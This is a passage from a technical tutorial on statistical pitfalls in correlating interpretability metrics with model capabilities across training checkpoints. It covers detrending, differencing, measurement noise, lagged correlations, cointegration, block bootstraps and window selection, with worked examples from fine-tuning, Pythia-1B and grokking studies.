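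Extra controls can also remove a real connection. Suppose an internal change X affects the weight norm W, and W in turn affects accuracy Y. If X and W correlate at 0.9, and so do W and Y, then X and Y correlate at 0.81 when there is no other link between them. Controlling for W gives

(0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0,

even though X causes Y. Statisticians call this over-adjustment.

The weight norm in grokking may be part of the process under study and not just a confounder. The partial correlation is the same in both cases, so the researcher needs other grounds for controlling for the weight norm.

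Loss is an even more awkward control, because both metrics may affect it. Training loss can fall because the network memorises examples or because it finds a general rule. If two independent metrics each measure one of these processes, and the loss depends equally on both metrics and on noise of the same size, the correlation between the metrics is zero, but it becomes −0.5 after controlling for loss. This happens because, among checkpoints with the same loss, those with more of one process tend to have less of the other.

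If the capability metric is test accuracy, controlling for test loss also removes most of the variation in the outcome. Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim. *TopoGeoScore* reports each metric's correlation with accuracy on unfamiliar data four ways: raw, controlling for epoch, controlling for ordinary validation accuracy, and controlling for both. Someone choosing a checkpoint already knows the validation accuracy, so it makes sense to test whether a metric adds information beyond it. The same control is too strict for someone who wants to know whether an internal structure is connected to the capability at all.

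Even controlling for training time can hide a real link. If X completely determines Y, X grows smoothly, and the researcher measures both with independent error, then subtracting the smooth trend leaves only measurement error, and the residuals don't correlate. A partial correlation near zero therefore means that the run contains no evidence of a link beyond the trend, but X and Y may still be linked.

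### Why this does not fix random walks

Detrending assumes that each metric is a fixed curve plus stationary fluctuations around it. A random walk has no such curve, but least squares will fit one anyway. Nelson and Kang (1983) found in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that regressing a random walk on time gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, regardless of its length. Ordinary tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one, and a standard correction for autocorrelation only partly reduces this bias.

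The residuals look deceptively well behaved. According to Nelson and Kang, they have only about 14% as much variation as the original series. (This is compatible with an R² of 0.44, which is based on variation around the average, if the 14% refers to variation around the walk's starting value. Theory gives 2/15, or 13%, for that case.) The residuals also swing above and below zero in an apparent cycle, which is an artefact of subtracting the line.

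Two series with slow, artificial cycles often line up by chance, just as short stretches of unrelated sine waves do. Nelson and Kang found this kind of spurious correlation between pairs of detrended random walks. Training for longer does not help, whether the values are detrended or raw.

Knowing whether a series follows a trend or a random walk would help in choosing a control. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Durlauf and Phillips, 1988) analyses mathematically what happens when a regression wrongly includes a time trend, and shows that standard F tests do not adequately distinguish a trend from a random walk but that the Durbin–Watson statistic is informative. This statistic is the sum of squared changes between neighbouring residuals, divided by the sum of the squared residuals. It is near 2 when the residuals are independent and near 0 when each is almost the same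 as the last. A low value after detrending means the partial correlation could be another coincidence. With only about 20 checkpoints, a value near 2 is weak evidence against that possibility.

### What happened in 90 fine-tuning runs

The fine-tuning study by Li, Fan and colleagues is unusually informative because it fitted several trend shapes to the same data. They fine-tuned three language models (RoBERTa-base, DeBERTa-v3-base and Qwen3-1.7B) on six classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and ran each combination of model and task five times. Each run lasted 10 epochs and gave 20 to 22 checkpoints.

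To measure how differently individual examples push on the weights, they took 128 fixed training examples and, at each checkpoint, computed the gradient of the loss on each one, restricted to certain weights in the last few layers. They took absolute values and rescaled each gradient to add up to 1. The resulting vector qᵢ records which weights example i pushes on, but not how hard. The main metric is the spread of these N vectors around their average q̄:

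D = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖qᵢ − q̄‖².

Li and colleagues expected D to grow with the gap between training and validation accuracy. In their account, a model first learns features that many examples share, and later has to fit features specific to a few examples, which help less on new data.

The accuracy gap did grow, from an average of 12.4 percentage points near epoch 2 to 16.7 at epoch 10, and it had an average correlation of 0.691 with the epoch number. These are the average correlations between D and the gap within a run:

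| Analysis | All runs: mean r | Positive runs (of 90) | Qwen3-1.7B: mean r | Positive runs (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.841 | 90 | 0.770 | 30 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 | 0.715 | 29 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 | 0.323 | 24 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 | 0.308 | 23 |
| One-epoch changes | 0.587 | 85 | 0.522 | 26 |

When Li and colleagues removed a linear trend, the association barely changed. Both curves rise quickly and then level off, so a straight line leaves a bend in both sets of residuals. The quadratic and logarithmic trends absorb much of that bend, and the correlation drops from 0.77 to about 0.45. Much of the correlation that survived linear detrending therefore came from the similar overall shape of the two curves, and the logarithmic example above shows that unrelated metrics can be just as similar in shape.

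The remaining 0.45 is harder to interpret. Some of it could still come from the curves' shared shape, since real training curves are not exactly quadratic or logarithmic. But if the gap levels off because the dispersion does, removing the curved trends has also removed part of a real effect. The last row of the table can't resolve this, because changes over an epoch are also larger early in training for both metrics. The most reasonable conclusion is that D and the gap tend to move together on a shorter timescale than the whole run, but much less closely than 0.841 suggests. Li and colleagues also intervened on the gradients in a separate experiment, which provides more direct evidence about causation.

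The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, which was fine-tuned by training small added matrices and a classifier while keeping the original weights fixed. With a quadratic or logarithmic trend removed, about a quarter of its runs have a negative or zero correlation. The correlation also varies widely between tasks. With a linear trend removed, it is 0.918 on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but only 0.300 on CoLA, the grammar task. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, removing the linear trend raises the correlation from 0.550 in levels to 0.800. This can happen when the short-term movements of two metrics are more closely correlated than their long-run trends.

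Li and colleagues treat each run, rather than each checkpoint, as a replicate. If the 1,870 checkpoints from the language runs were independent, a pooled correlation of 0.05 would be significant. Within a single run, after a quadratic trend is removed, a correlation would have to be about 0.45 to reach the 5% level, even if the residuals were independent. A typical run is therefore inconclusive on its own, and the evidence is that the correlation has the same sign in 82 of 90 runs. The raw correlation was positive in every run, and from this Li and colleagues calculate, using a 95% interval, that it would be positive in at least 96% of such runs.

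That figure applies to repeats of the same 18 combinations of model and task. All runs of one model start from the same pretrained weights, and the seed changes only the order of the data and the starting values of the newly added parts. Three models is a small sample for a claim about language models in general.

Li and colleagues also report level correlations after smoothing the metrics with LOWESS, which replaces each value with the prediction of a line fitted to its nearest neighbours, here about six checkpoints. Smoothing raised the average level correlation from 0.841 to 0.895, and the average for one-epoch changes from 0.587 to 0.774. It removes noise specific to each metric, so the trend makes up a larger share of the remaining variance, but it adds no information about the connection between the metrics. If a shared trend explains 80% of the variance in each of two otherwise unrelated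 metrics, averaging over five checkpoints reduces independent noise to a fifth of its variance and raises their correlation from about 0.80 to about 0.95.

Smoothing also makes chance correlations more likely, even when there is no trend. After a five-point moving average, twenty independent values carry only about as much information as six, because neighbouring averages share most of their data. Smoothing can also uncover real correlations hidden by measurement noise, but an increase in correlation looks the same whether it comes from chance or from reduced noise. Li and colleagues present the smoothed correlations next to the raw ones, which is much more useful than reporting the smoothed ones alone because readers can see the difference.

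One could object that they tuned the metric to produce the association, since they chose how many layers to monitor in each model by looking for the strongest correlation with the gap on BoolQ, in short preliminary runs with different seeds. This seems to have had little effect on the results. Without BoolQ, the level correlation averages 0.825 and is positive in all 75 remaining runs.

A coarser version of the metric adds up each example's gradient shares within whole groups of weights before measuring the spread. In the same runs, its level correlation with the gap averaged 0.538, falling to 0.388 after linear detrending. Not every metric computed from these gradients therefore follows the gap as closely as D does. This is some evidence against general drift explaining everything, although the coarser metric may discard too much information.

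In another experiment, detrending removed the association. Li and colleagues trained an image model on artificial data in 15 runs and compared D with the gap in loss instead of accuracy. The level correlation was positive in every run and averaged 0.830, nearly as high as in the language study. After they removed a linear trend, the correlation averaged −0.145 and was positive in only 6 runs. For the accuracy gap in the same experiment, the correlation was still 0.552 after the same detrending. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's growing confidence, which can widen the loss gap without changing any predictions.

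## Correlating changes instead of levels

Detrending requires a guess about the shape of the trend, and it fails on random walks. Differencing needs no such guess. The researcher replaces each value of a metric by its change since an earlier checkpoint, usually the one just before it,

Δxₜ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁,

and then correlates the changes in one metric with the changes in the other. A positive result means that the two metrics tend to rise by more than usual over the same intervals.

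### What differencing removes

If a metric follows a straight line with noise around it, xₜ = α + βt + uₜ, its changes are

Δxₜ = β + uₜ − uₜ₋₁.

Taking changes turns a linear trend into its constant slope β, which has no effect on a correlation. In a random walk, the change Δxₜ is the latest independent step, without the earlier steps that accumulate in the level. The levels of two unrelated random walks of 100 checkpoints often correlate at 0.5 or more in either direction, but their changes rarely correlate beyond 0.20.

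In the example with eight checkpoints, differencing leaves seven pairs of changes:

| Checkpoints | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in X | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Change in Y | 10 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Both metrics change by 9.43 on average, and

r = −18.3 / √(109.7 × 45.7) ≈ −0.26.

With only seven changes, this correlation is not distinguishable from zero. It would need an absolute value of about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.85 to 0.61. The 0.99 correlation between levels does not appear in the changes, but the data are still compatible with a fairly strong correlation in either direction.

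Differencing also helps with metrics that fluctuate slowly around a stable level. In a first-order autoregressive series with autocorrelation a, successive changes have an autocorrelation of −(1 − a)/2, which is only −0.025 for a = 0.95. In the earlier example of 100 checkpoints, where both metrics had an autocorrelation of 0.95, the effective sample size was about 5 for the levels. It is about 98 for the 99 changes, so the ordinary significance test is nearly right for them.

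Curved trends are harder to remove. If a metric rises like the logarithm of training time, its changes shrink over the run and so have a trend of their own. Suppose two unrelated metrics both follow such a curve over 100 evenly spaced checkpoints. How much of the curve survives differencing depends on the noise:

| Share of variance the curve explains | Level correlation | Correlation of changes |
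|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.82 |

When the trend is curved, differencing works well for noisy metrics because the noise is much larger than the trend that remains. It barely works for very smooth metrics, and smoothing the metrics first makes the problem worse. Differencing twice would turn a quadratic trend into a constant, but it multiplies the variance of independent noise by six.

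When a metric jumps suddenly between two checkpoints, the whole jump appears in a single change. Test accuracy in grokking can do this when checkpoints are far apart. If 100 pairs of changes are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 1, except that both metrics jump by 20 over the same interval, their Pearson correlation is about 0.80. If the jumps fall in different intervals, even neighbouring ones, the correlation is about zero. The shared jump adds only about 0.03 to Spearman's coefficient, because that coefficient uses only ranks.

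### The cost in measurement noise

Each change combines the measurement errors of two checkpoints, so if the errors are independent with variance σ², the change has an error variance of 2σ². This matters little if the true value also varies freely from one checkpoint to the next. If the true value moves slowly, it differs very little between neighbouring checkpoints, and most of the measured change is noise.

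Suppose two metrics measure exactly the same underlying signal, a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.01, and each adds its own independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. That is about the sampling error of an accuracy of 70% measured on 500 questions. Over a gap of k checkpoints, the signal's change has a variance of 0.0001k and the noise adds 2 × 0.0004, so the correlation is

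r = 0.0001k / (0.0001k + 0.0008) = k / (k + 8).

Over one checkpoint the two metrics correlate at only 0.11, although they measure the same thing. Over sixteen they correlate at 0.67. Wider gaps leave fewer separate changes to correlate, but up to a point the exchange is favourable. The last two columns give a rough estimate of what a researcher needs for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, treating non-overlapping changes as independent:

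| Gap in checkpoints | Correlation of changes | Changes needed | Checkpoints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 630 | 630 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 68 | 270 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 29 | 230 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 15 | 240 |

Starting a change at every checkpoint gives more changes for a wide gap, but they overlap heavily. With 100 checkpoints and a gap of 16, there are 84 changes, which for two unrelated random walks carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

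The one-epoch changes in the fine-tuning study by Li and colleagues overlap less. The researchers paired each checkpoint with the one nearest to an epoch later, and the actual gaps were 0.980 to 1.011 epochs. With about two checkpoints per epoch, each change shares about half its interval with the next, so a run's changes are equivalent to perhaps two-thirds as many independent ones. This overlap has little effect on the study's count of positive runs.

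When possible, reducing the noise directly is better than widening the gap between checkpoints. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions helps because most answers stay the same between neighbouring checkpoints, so much of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

The noise in a metric's changes can be estimated from their autocorrelation. Independent noise gives neighbouring changes an autocorrelation of −0.5, because an error that raises one change lowers the next by the same amount. If the signal's own steps are independent, the share of the change variance that comes from noise is minus twice the observed autocorrelation. In the example above, the autocorrelation over one checkpoint is −0.44, so noise accounts for 89% of the variance. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.11 by the remaining 11% recovers the true value of 1. The correction is sensitive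 to small errors in the autocorrelation, and an estimate of −0.40 instead of −0.44 would have given 0.56.

Processing a metric can create negative autocorrelation that is easy to mistake for a property of training. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) tested whether the fluctuations in an image classifier's loss on individual training images are independent from epoch to epoch. After subtracting a five-epoch moving average, the fluctuations had an autocorrelation of −0.298 at one epoch and −0.348 at two. Independent noise gives −0.30 and −0.35 after the same subtraction, so these values are not evidence against independence. With a straight line subtracted instead, the autocorrelation at one epoch was −0.025, close to the bias of about −0.021 that this method introduces. Running simulated noise through the same processing is an easy check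 on any differenced analysis too.

Noise can also create a correlation if both metrics share it, for instance because the researcher computes them on the same small batch of text. Correlating each change in one metric with the previous and next changes in the other helps to detect this. If momentary deviations in the two metrics correlate at 0.6, simultaneous changes also correlate at 0.6, but changes one checkpoint apart correlate at −0.3 in both directions, because each deviation reverses at the next checkpoint. Lasting changes that the metrics share don't produce these negative correlations. A momentary deviation may also come from the network itself shifting briefly and recovering, so the researcher needs a second measurement on different data to tell this apart from measurement error.

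### Unevenly spaced checkpoints

Differencing turns a straight line into a constant only if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. Otherwise each change is the slope times the length of the gap, and two unrelated metrics with steady trends will both change most over the longest gaps.

The Pythia models are a common case. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) designed them for research on how language models develop during training. Each model has 154 checkpoints, at step 0, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Neighbouring checkpoints are therefore one step apart at the beginning and 1,000 steps apart for most of the run.

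Many studies use fewer checkpoints, with gaps that keep growing. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) measured Pythia models at 20 checkpoints: 0, the powers of two from 1 to 512, then 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on to 128,000, and finally 143,000. This spacing is sensible for covering very different stages of training but would be poor for differencing. If two unrelated metrics each followed a straight line that explained 90% of their variance over these checkpoints, their changes would still correlate at about 0.39, rising to about 0.87 if the lines explained 99%. Most of that correlation comes from the single interval between steps 64,000 and 128,000.

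Dividing each change by the length of its gap makes the trend constant again but distorts the noise. If every checkpoint has the same measurement error, the error in a rate of change over one step is 1,000 times the error over 1,000 steps, so the first few checkpoints would dominate the result. For a random walk measured without noise, the right divisor is the square root of the gap. The simplest solution for Pythia is to use only the 143 checkpoints from step 1,000 on, which are evenly spaced. A researcher who needs the earlier checkpoints can add the gap length as a control variable.

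Biderman and colleagues trained all the Pythia models on the same data in the same order. An unusual stretch of text can therefore disturb several models at the same step and make the changes in their metrics correlate, so models of different sizes are not fully independent replicates even after differencing.

### Delayed effects

Suppose an internal metric is a random walk, and test accuracy follows it exactly, but two checkpoints late. Over a long run, their levels will correlate strongly, but their simultaneous changes won't correlate. Each change in accuracy repeats the step that the internal metric took two checkpoints earlier, which is independent of the step it is taking now.

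The lagged correlation of changes looks for such delays. It pairs each change in x with the change in y that comes k checkpoints later,

rₖ = corr(Δxₜ, Δyₜ₊ₖ),

and the researcher calculates it for a range of positive and negative k. In the example, it is 1 at k = 2 and near zero elsewhere. A longer gap can also pick up a short delay. With changes over 16 checkpoints and a delay of four, the two intervals share three-quarters of the underlying steps, so the simultaneous correlation is 0.75.

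Searching over lags increases the risk of chance findings. If two unrelated metrics are compared at 21 lags, from −10 to 10, the chance that at least one correlation reaches the 5% significance level is roughly two in three. For 100 changes, a Bonferroni correction raises the required correlation from 0.20 to 0.30. Choosing the lag on one run and testing it on others avoids much of the problem.

Processing can shift the apparent lag. Averaging each accuracy value with the four before it delays the accuracy curve by two checkpoints, so a metric that moves at the same time as accuracy will seem to lead it. Even a real lead doesn't prove causation, because a change in the learning rate could affect the internal metric at once and accuracy later. The Granger causality test, which Clive Granger introduced in 1969, is stricter because it checks whether past values of one series improve a forecast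 of the other that already uses the other's own past. Economists still generally interpret a positive result as evidence that one series helps predict the other, not that it causes it.

### When the link is in the levels

The two noisy measurements of one random walk show that differencing can discard the best evidence of a connection. Their changes from one checkpoint to the next correlate at 0.11, but the metrics stay close together because the difference between them is only noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 however long training continues. If they were unrelated random walks with steps of the same size, the standard deviation of their difference would reach 0.14 after 100 checkpoints and keep growing.

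Economists call this kind of connection cointegration. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, define it for series that become stationary only after differencing. Such series are cointegrated if some weighted sum of their levels is already stationary, as x − y is in the example. Engle and Granger interpret such a sum as a long-run equilibrium from which the series depart only temporarily.

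This has a consequence for how the series change. If y has risen too far above its usual relation to x, then y tends to fall back, or x to catch up. An error correction model includes this through a term for the previous departure,

Δyₜ = −λ(yₜ₋₁ − b·xₜ₋₁) + other terms,

where b is the long-run ratio and λ is the fraction of the departure that y makes up by the next checkpoint. A regression that uses only changes has no such term, so it leaves out the part of the relationship that keeps the two series together.

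To test for cointegration, a researcher can regress one metric on the other in levels and check whether the residuals are stationary. The check needs stricter thresholds than an ordinary stationarity test, because least squares has already chosen the combination that varies least. It also needs a long series, because with 20 checkpoints it is hard to tell whether the residuals return to zero or just haven't drifted away yet.

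This test can also mislead on training curves, because any two metrics with straight-line trends have a weighted sum in which the trends cancel, whether or not the metrics are connected. In the eight-checkpoint example, X − Y is 0, −4, 4, 0, 0, −4, 4, 0, which is stable even though the deviations of X and Y are unrelated. A stable combination is informative only if both metrics wander differently from run to run and still stay together. Several runs are therefore much more useful than one longer run. If y follows x upwards in one run and downwards in another, a fixed schedule cannot explain it.

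### Sensitivity and ablation in Pythia-1B

Ji, Wang and Sun apply differencing to interpretability metrics in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task, where the model reads a string of nested brackets and must predict the correct closing bracket. They measured all 144 of the model's components at all 154 checkpoints. The components are 128 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately.

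Ji, Wang and Sun wanted to know whether two measures of a component's importance agree. For the first, they ablated the component by setting its output to zero, then measured how far the model's predictions moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. The second is the Fisher trace, which condenses the Fisher information for the component's weights into one number. Shifting the weights at random by a small amount r, relative to their typical size, produces an average KL divergence of about r² times the Fisher trace. They expected the two measures to rise and fall together, because the predictions should depend more on both the output and the weights of a more important component.

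They set aside six checkpoints for choosing their settings and used the other 148 for the statistics. For each component they calculated three rank correlations between its Fisher trace and its ablation effect. The medians over the 144 components were:

| Analysis | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Raw levels | 0.59 |
| Levels, controlling for loss, weight scale and training step | 0.15 |
| Changes between neighbouring checkpoints, with the same controls | 0.51 |

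With the controls added, the association in levels nearly vanishes, but it is strong in the changes. This is probably because the controls don't remove all of the slow movements. The Fisher trace of a typical component fell by a factor of about nine during training and rose again late, which a linear control for training step can't capture. If the remaining slow movements differ between the two metrics, they hide the agreement over shorter periods. Differencing removes most of them.

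Controlling for training step also accounts for the uneven spacing of Pythia's checkpoints, provided the step number is differenced like the other variables, because the change in step number is the length of the gap. Ji, Wang and Sun describe doing this in a related analysis of pairs of components. They exclude any change that involves one of the six checkpoints they had set aside, which leaves 143 changes, 135 of which span exactly 1,000 steps.

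### Intervals from a block bootstrap

The association between changes was positive for 97% of the components. Ji, Wang and Sun used a block bootstrap to find out how stable it was for each component. An ordinary bootstrap builds many artificial data sets by drawing single observations at random, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic on each data set. This destroys the order of the checkpoints and makes dependent observations look independent. A block bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive checkpoints, here 16 at a time, so that each value keeps most of its neighbours. The resulting interval for the association lay above zero for 88% of the components.

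If a researcher joins blocks before differencing, the step from the end of one block to the start of the next becomes a large false change. In their analysis of pairs, Ji, Wang and Sun avoided this by making sure that no change crossed an artificial boundary. They also drew the same blocks for every pair, which preserves fluctuations that affect many components at once, and repeated the analysis with blocks of 8 and 32.

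A run of this length has only about nine blocks of 16, so the intervals are approximate. All the components also belong to one model in one run, and a disturbance to the whole model at one checkpoint can produce the same correlation in many of them. The 88% figure therefore does not amount to well over a hundred independent confirmations.

### A mismatch check

To measure how much of the association the components share, Ji, Wang and Sun deliberately paired each component's Fisher trace with the wrong ablation results. They used either the median ablation effect of all components at each checkpoint or the effect of one other component chosen at random. They ran the same check on two further metrics. The gain Fisher measures how fast the predictions change when one slightly scales a component's output up or down. The direction count is a soft count of the directions in which changing the component's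 weights noticeably affects the predictions. These are the median correlations between changes:

| Metric | Component's own ablation | Median ablation effect | Random other component's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Changes in a component's Fisher trace correlate almost as strongly with changes in the whole model's median ablation effect as with changes in the component's own ablation effect. Differencing removed the slow trend but left fluctuations that affect the whole model from one checkpoint to the next. These fluctuations remain after controlling for changes in the loss.

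The similar correlations of 0.51 and 0.50 make the Fisher trace look less specific to its component than it is. The median over 144 components averages out their individual fluctuations, so it is much less noisy than any single component's ablation effect. A fairer comparison is with the ablation effect of another single component, which lowers the correlation to 0.26. About half of the association therefore seems to come from the model as a whole, and half from the component itself or a group of components that resemble it. Consistent with this, 82% of the components had a higher correlation with their own ablation effect than the typical mismatched correlation. Controlling for the median ablation effect would test the component-specific part more directly.

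A separate experiment suggests why the Fisher trace behaves this way. For 33 of the components, Ji, Wang and Sun built hybrid models that combined weights from two checkpoints about 6,000 steps apart, to find which weights had caused each change in the Fisher trace. Later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the change, earlier parts for 35%, and the component's own weights for 21%. Because most of the change came from elsewhere in the network, this would help explain why many components show it at once.

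The gain Fisher is clearly specific to its component, but its correlation of 0.97 with ablation mainly shows that small and complete removals have proportionate effects. Ablation scales the component's output to zero, while the gain Fisher measures the effect of scaling it very slightly. The high correlation also weakens the finding that the Fisher trace has almost no association with ablation (0.07 in changes) after controlling for the gain Fisher, because that control leaves only about 6% of the variance in ablation's effect to explain.

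The direction count is a more informative comparison because it is specific to its component without being nearly the same measurement as ablation. However, it tracks ablation mainly for components outside the bracket-matching circuit, the 26 components that Ji, Wang and Sun had identified through interventions as carrying out the task. Changes in the count correlated with ablation at 0.47 for the other 118 components and only 0.09 for those in the circuit. Ji, Wang and Sun attribute the difference to circuit components growing more influential along directions that the count already includes.

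Measurement noise does not seem to be the main limit on the Fisher trace result. For the same 33 components, changes in the two metrics between neighbouring checkpoints correlated at 0.55. If noise were the main obstacle, the correlation should have risen over longer gaps, but it was 0.44 over gaps of about 6,000 steps. This comparison is rough because it uses only 27 of the longer changes. The researchers also repeated the measurements on a new set of bracket strings and again found 0.55. They used the same set for both metrics each time, so pairing the Fisher trace from one set with the ablations from the other would be a stronger test for shared noise.

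### Associations that vanish after differencing

Another comparison in the study by Ji, Wang and Sun had the opposite result. They measured how well a linear readout of the model's activations could recover the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, which the model learns to represent during training. They correlated this with an older kind of sensitivity estimate, which disturbs each weight by several times its typical size. The median correlation was 0.75 for raw levels and 0.60 after removing a linear trend in checkpoint order, but 0.05 for changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

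When two metrics correlate in level but their changes over short intervals do not, the obvious explanation is that they share only a slow, curved trend. But noise from the short random sampling process behind the estimate could also hide a real connection over such intervals, as could a delay between the metrics. Repeating the comparison over longer gaps and at several lags would help separate these possibilities.

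Differencing can also remove a misleading negative correlation. Ji, Wang and Sun added up the Fisher traces of the eight attention heads in the model's first layer and compared the total with the effect of removing all eight together. The correlation between levels was −0.38, because the total was lowest at step 6,000 and the effect of removal was largest at step 15,000. The correlation between changes was 0.03, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20.

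They contrast this with a correlation of 0.71 between the same total and the summed effects of removing the heads one at a time, and conclude that the Fisher trace reflects the heads' individual contributions, not their joint one. But the 0.71 correlation uses KL divergence to measure the effect of removal, while the 0.03 correlation uses the model's preference for the correct bracket over an incorrect one. On that second measure, the correlation for individual removals is 0.22, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.40. This overlaps the interval for the 0.03 correlation, so the evidence for a difference is much weaker when both correlations use the same measure.

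## Choosing which stretch of training to analyse

Restricting the window changes which checkpoints go into a correlation, whereas detrending and differencing change the values. A researcher might leave out the first few thousand steps, when nearly every metric moves, and a long final stretch in which both metrics only drift. The correlation then measures whether the two metrics move together in the part of the run where the capability changes.

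Early training can mislead badly. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured how much an image classifier's internal representations of different classes overlap, and tested for changes from epoch to epoch. With a measure that grew with the overall scale of the representations, every significant change in the first epoch pointed the wrong way, because the representations were spreading out so fast. (Majhi's own remedy was a measure that ignores scale, which also keeps the first epoch in the analysis.)

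### Two unrelated jumps

Suppose each metric is flat except for one upward jump. X goes from 0 to 1 at a fraction a of the run, and Y does the same at a later fraction b. Over evenly spaced checkpoints, X has mean 1 − a and variance a(1 − a), and Y has mean 1 − b and variance b(1 − b). Both equal 1 only after b, so their product has mean 1 − b, and their covariance is (1 − b) − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a(1 − b). Dividing by the standard deviations gives

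r = √[a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))].

If one metric jumps at 50% of the run and another at 60%, their correlation over the whole run is 0.82. In the window from 45% to 65%, the same jumps come a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, and the correlation is 0.33.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of lengths. If the window contains a stretch p before the first jump, a gap g between the jumps and a stretch q after the second, then

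r = √[p/(p + g) · q/(q + g)].

The correlation depends only on how long the flat stretches are compared with the gap. Continuing to train after both jumps raises it, although nothing more happens to either metric. For the jumps at 50% and 60%:

| Window (% of the run) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.82 |
| 25–85 | 0.71 |
| 40–70 | 0.50 |
| 45–65 | 0.33 |
| 48–62 | 0.17 |
| 55–75 | undefined, because X is constant |

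Two upward jumps can never correlate negatively. If they occur at independent random times in a run, their median correlation is 0.44, and the correlation exceeds 0.7 in nearly a quarter of cases.

Adding checkpoints makes the result look more certain without adding evidence. With 40 checkpoints between 45% and 65% of the run, the ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the correlation of 0.33. With 200 checkpoints in the same window, the p-value is roughly one in a million. Each curve still contains only one event, and observing more events requires more runs.

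### Fixing the window by a rule

A window is easiest to defend if the researcher sets it by a rule that doesn't use the interpretability metric under test. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, do this in a study of grokking on small arithmetic and logic tasks. They divide each run at three points:

- Training accuracy reaches 99% and stays there for at least three checkpoints.
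- Test accuracy, smoothed over five checkpoints, passes 5% of its eventual maximum and stays above it for at least three checkpoints.
- Test accuracy passes 95% of that maximum in the same way.

The stretch between the first two points is the plateau, and the stretch between the last two is the transition. The rule depends on the eventual maximum, so a researcher can apply it only after the run has finished. The windows can therefore be used to describe a run, but not in a forecast.

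The rule also leaves one bias if the capability metric is test accuracy. The transition window is defined as the period when accuracy rises from 5% to 95% of its maximum, so any interpretability metric that also rises then will correlate with accuracy. Setting the window from other runs avoids this bias, provided the transition happens at a similar time in all of them.

Choosing the stretch with a rule based on the tested metric is worse. Li, Agrawal and colleagues divide the pretraining of OLMo and Pythia models into a warmup, an "entropy-seeking" phase in which the representation spreads into more directions, and a "compression-seeking" phase in which it contracts. These phases describe the geometry well, but using them as windows for testing effective rank would be circular. Effective rank rises throughout one phase and falls throughout the next by construction, so within either phase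 it would correlate strongly with anything else that moved steadily.

Yule's two sine waves are a quarter of a cycle apart and uncorrelated over a full cycle. If an analyst cuts the cycle wherever either wave turns, the correlation between the waves is 0.92 or −0.92 in each of the four pieces. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar increase for a gap between singular values, after dividing training into phases named for the gap's rise, plateau and collapse. The absolute correlation between the gap and validation loss was about 0.67 overall, 0.86 in the collapse phase and 0.94 when the study segmented the run by derivatives. The increase may reflect a closer relationship within phases, but cutting the curves where they turn would produce much of it anyway.

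Picking a window after looking at the curves amounts to searching for a correlation, even if the analyst never computes the correlations of the rejected windows. If two unrelated random walks of 100 checkpoints are cut into five windows of 20, each window has about a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.83, and the chance of at least one such correlation is about 23%. Sliding the window along one checkpoint at a time raises that chance further. The ordinary significance test would give a correlation this large a p-value below one in 100,000. Choosing the window on one run and then using the same window on the others avoids this selection bias in the other runs.

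Two rules can give conflicting results even when both are fixed in advance. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) relabelled the windows of its runs by weight-norm percentile and got the opposite ranking from its original labels. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that its metric is more than a stand-in for the weight norm.

### Plateau, transition and post-transition windows

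Test accuracy barely changes on the plateau, so its correlation with any other metric mostly reflects noise. A plateau window is still useful for checking whether the interpretability metric changes while accuracy does not, as Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss does.

Researchers also use the plateau to relate metrics to the time left before grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) fitted the same type of curve to seven predictors at 1,436 evaluation points from before the transition. Its entropy-based metric explained about 51% of the variance, and none of the others explained more than 38%. The comparison between predictors is more informative than the absolute figures, because the time left falls by one step with every training step in a run, so any metric that drifts steadily on the plateau will explain some of the variance.

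Most researchers want to know whether the two metrics change together when the capability appears, and a transition window addresses that question. It excludes drift before and after the window, but if both metrics rise monotonically within it, the shared-trend problem remains. Suppose X rises like the square root of the time since the window opened, and Y rises like its square. Halfway through, X has completed 71% of its rise and Y only 25%, yet their Pearson correlation over the window is 0.90 and their Spearman correlation is 1. Removing a linear trend within the window changes the Pearson correlation to −0.90, because X's rise slows while Y's accelerates. Neither the 0.90 nor the −0.90 is evidence for or against a connection between the metrics.

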